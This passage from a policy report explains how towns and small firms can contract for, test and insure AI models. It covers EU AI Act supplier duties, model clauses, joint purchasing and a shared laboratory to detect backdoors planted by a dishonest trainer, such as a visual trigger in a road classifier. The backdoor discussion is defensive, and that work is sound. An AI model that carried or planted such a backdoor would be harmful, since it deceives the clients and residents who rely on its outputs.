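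A duty on suppliers could help small clients more. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. These services include model training and retraining, according to the explanatory text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*. A bank could cite this article if its trainer withheld information by calling everything a trade secret, but the article also protects trade secrets, so the two could still disagree about what the trainer must disclose. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) cautions that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act defines.

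The duty doesn't extend to people who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. If a client builds a high-risk system on a small image network released under such a licence in a public collection, the network's publisher doesn't have to make an agreement with the client.

A client can also become a provider by repurposing someone else's system, for example by using a general chatbot to decide who gets help with rent. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a cautious company might well do so.

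None of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply had been published, and it covers quality management.

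Systems already in use when the duties start are generally exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. But Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* quotes an exception for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A town that commissions such a model now should put the supplier's duties in the contract, because documentation may be hard to get from the trainer four years later.

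### Guidance that binds nobody by itself

The EU also offers ready-made contract terms for public bodies that buy AI. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* come in a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for others. Even the light version probably covers more than a small town would think of by itself. It includes terms on documentation, logging, data governance and cybersecurity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*.

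*EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, from IAPP, points out that the clauses are voluntary. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is marked as a working document, not an official position. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the 2025 update "really minor" and says the accompanying commentary gives buyers little help in applying the clauses. A town would still have to fit the clauses into the rest of its contract.

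The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers risks including data poisoning. One of its 13 principles, as listed in Business Wales' *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, is to secure the supply chain. But Jackson (2025), in *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice for Companies Developing AI*, notes that other guidelines cover vendors who only sell models or components, so a firm that trains a model and hands it over may fall outside the code. The European standard EN 304 223 builds on the code, but techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that a method for assessing compliance was still in development, so a trainer's claim to comply may be hard to check.

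A US town buys AI under the same state and local rules as pencils and school buses, as Johnson and colleagues put it. The Biden administration's 2024 AI requirements and the Trump administration memoranda that replaced them in April 2025 both address federal agencies. State rules differ, so a town should ask its state purchasing office whether any special terms apply.

| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Does it bind a town or a small firm? |
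|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, in the EU, if it provides or uses a high-risk system |
| EU model clauses | Voluntary, updated March 2025 | Only if the contract includes them |
| NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks | Voluntary guidance | No |
| UK code of practice | Voluntary, published January 2025 | No |
| EN 304 223 | Adopted European standard | Only if a contract or law requires it |
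| US federal purchasing memoranda | Instructions to federal agencies | Not a town, and a firm only through a federal contract |

Voluntary documents can still be useful in a contract. A trainer could promise to protect the client against attacks that NIST lists, including tampering with the source code, instead of promising "adequate security".

### Buying and testing together

The GovAI Coalition, a network of American local governments, shares free templates. Vendors fill in its FactSheet to disclose what data they trained a model on and how they tested it, and its Vendor Agreement requires them to monitor the system, allow audits and deal with incidents. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues interviewed planned to pick out the items that mattered most to them. A small town could do the same at almost no cost, although employees of smaller cities were less likely to know about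 such networks.

Templates don't give a town bargaining power, and vendors often declined to fill in the FactSheet. *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (Autio, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), a study funded by Google Cloud, had called for better contract templates and auditing tools. The later interviews suggest that a template helps only if the buyer is willing and able to turn the vendor down.

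A trainer that would refuse to hand over checkpoints for one town's $16,400 contract may agree if twenty towns want the same kind of road classifier, because their contracts are worth $328,000 together. In a similar existing practice, a city can often "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated. The city usually gets the same terms without renegotiation, however, so its contract will usually include a good audit clause only if the first one did. The first town to sign should therefore get the most legal help, ideally paid for by all of them.

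Reese and colleagues judge it impractical for a single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on. They recommend that organisations get a dedicated team or certification body to test models before critical use. Some city employees also wanted a third party to vet products.

A shared laboratory would make backdoor detection much more affordable. Training 200 road classifiers for comparison would cost one town $40,000, but twenty towns using the same architecture could split the bill and pay $2,000 each. The laboratory could employ a specialist that none of them can afford alone, and repeat training runs for members on request. Because it would examine many models from the same trainer, it could also find statistical traces too faint to detect in one model. No test rules out every backdoor, so the laboratory's certificates should list the tests it ran and the kinds of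 backdoor those tests are likely to miss.

Public computing facilities would help less with the town's own project. Computing accounts for $2,000 of the $16,400, so free computing would save about 12%. The EU has launched AI Factories, which give start-ups and small firms access to public supercomputers and advice, and many clients may find the advice more useful than the computing. A public facility with no stake in road repairs would also be a good place to repeat a training run or to host protected hardware for the residents' records.

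Insurance can pay for a loss but does little to uncover its cause. A town can't claim for a backdoor that nobody notices, and without known cases an insurer has no claims history to base a price on, so it might exclude the risk or charge a lot to cover it. Insurance is more useful when the trainer holds it, because it gives the town some hope of collecting damages from a firm with few assets. The town should still read the exclusions, since liability policies commonly don't cover deliberate wrongdoing by the insured firm and so may pay for an honest mistake but not for a backdoor the firm sold to an attacker.

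### Cost, lock-in and reliance on one checker

Some trainers will raise their price or decline to bid if a contract is too demanding. That could be a loss for a town buying a road classifier, where the most likely problems are carelessness and skimped work. But several useful terms cost an honest trainer very little, because it already has the weights, settings and log, and can hash the files in minutes. The town could ask every bidder for these items and hashes, and ask for separate prices on expensive items such as an outside audit. It can then decide whether an audit is worth $3,000, though a bank with a loan classifier should probably pay for one.

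Joint purchasing can also make the towns more dependent on the vendor. If all twenty use the same firm and it raises its prices, none of them can turn to a neighbour with an alternative. Johnson and colleagues heard of cities that struggled to leave vendors whose products had become part of their infrastructure. The group can limit this dependence by owning the weights and training program, keeping contracts short, and having a second company retrain the model once to show that it can be done. Retraining the road classifier would take about $200 of computing and some days of labour.

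A shared model creates another danger, because one blue cross would trigger the backdoor in twenty towns. A paving company that operates in all of them would gain more from a bribe. The towns could share the contract and the laboratory but pay extra to have separate models trained. This would protect them against a fault in a single training run, but not against a dishonest vendor that planted the same backdoor in every model.

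The laboratory may be careless, or a large trainer that pays its fees may put pressure on it. The towns should pay the fees themselves, and occasionally test the laboratory by sending it a model in which a university group has secretly planted a backdoor. If the laboratory misses six out of ten of these, the towns learn that its approval is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. A second laboratory would help only if it used different methods, since similar detectors tend to make the same mistakes.
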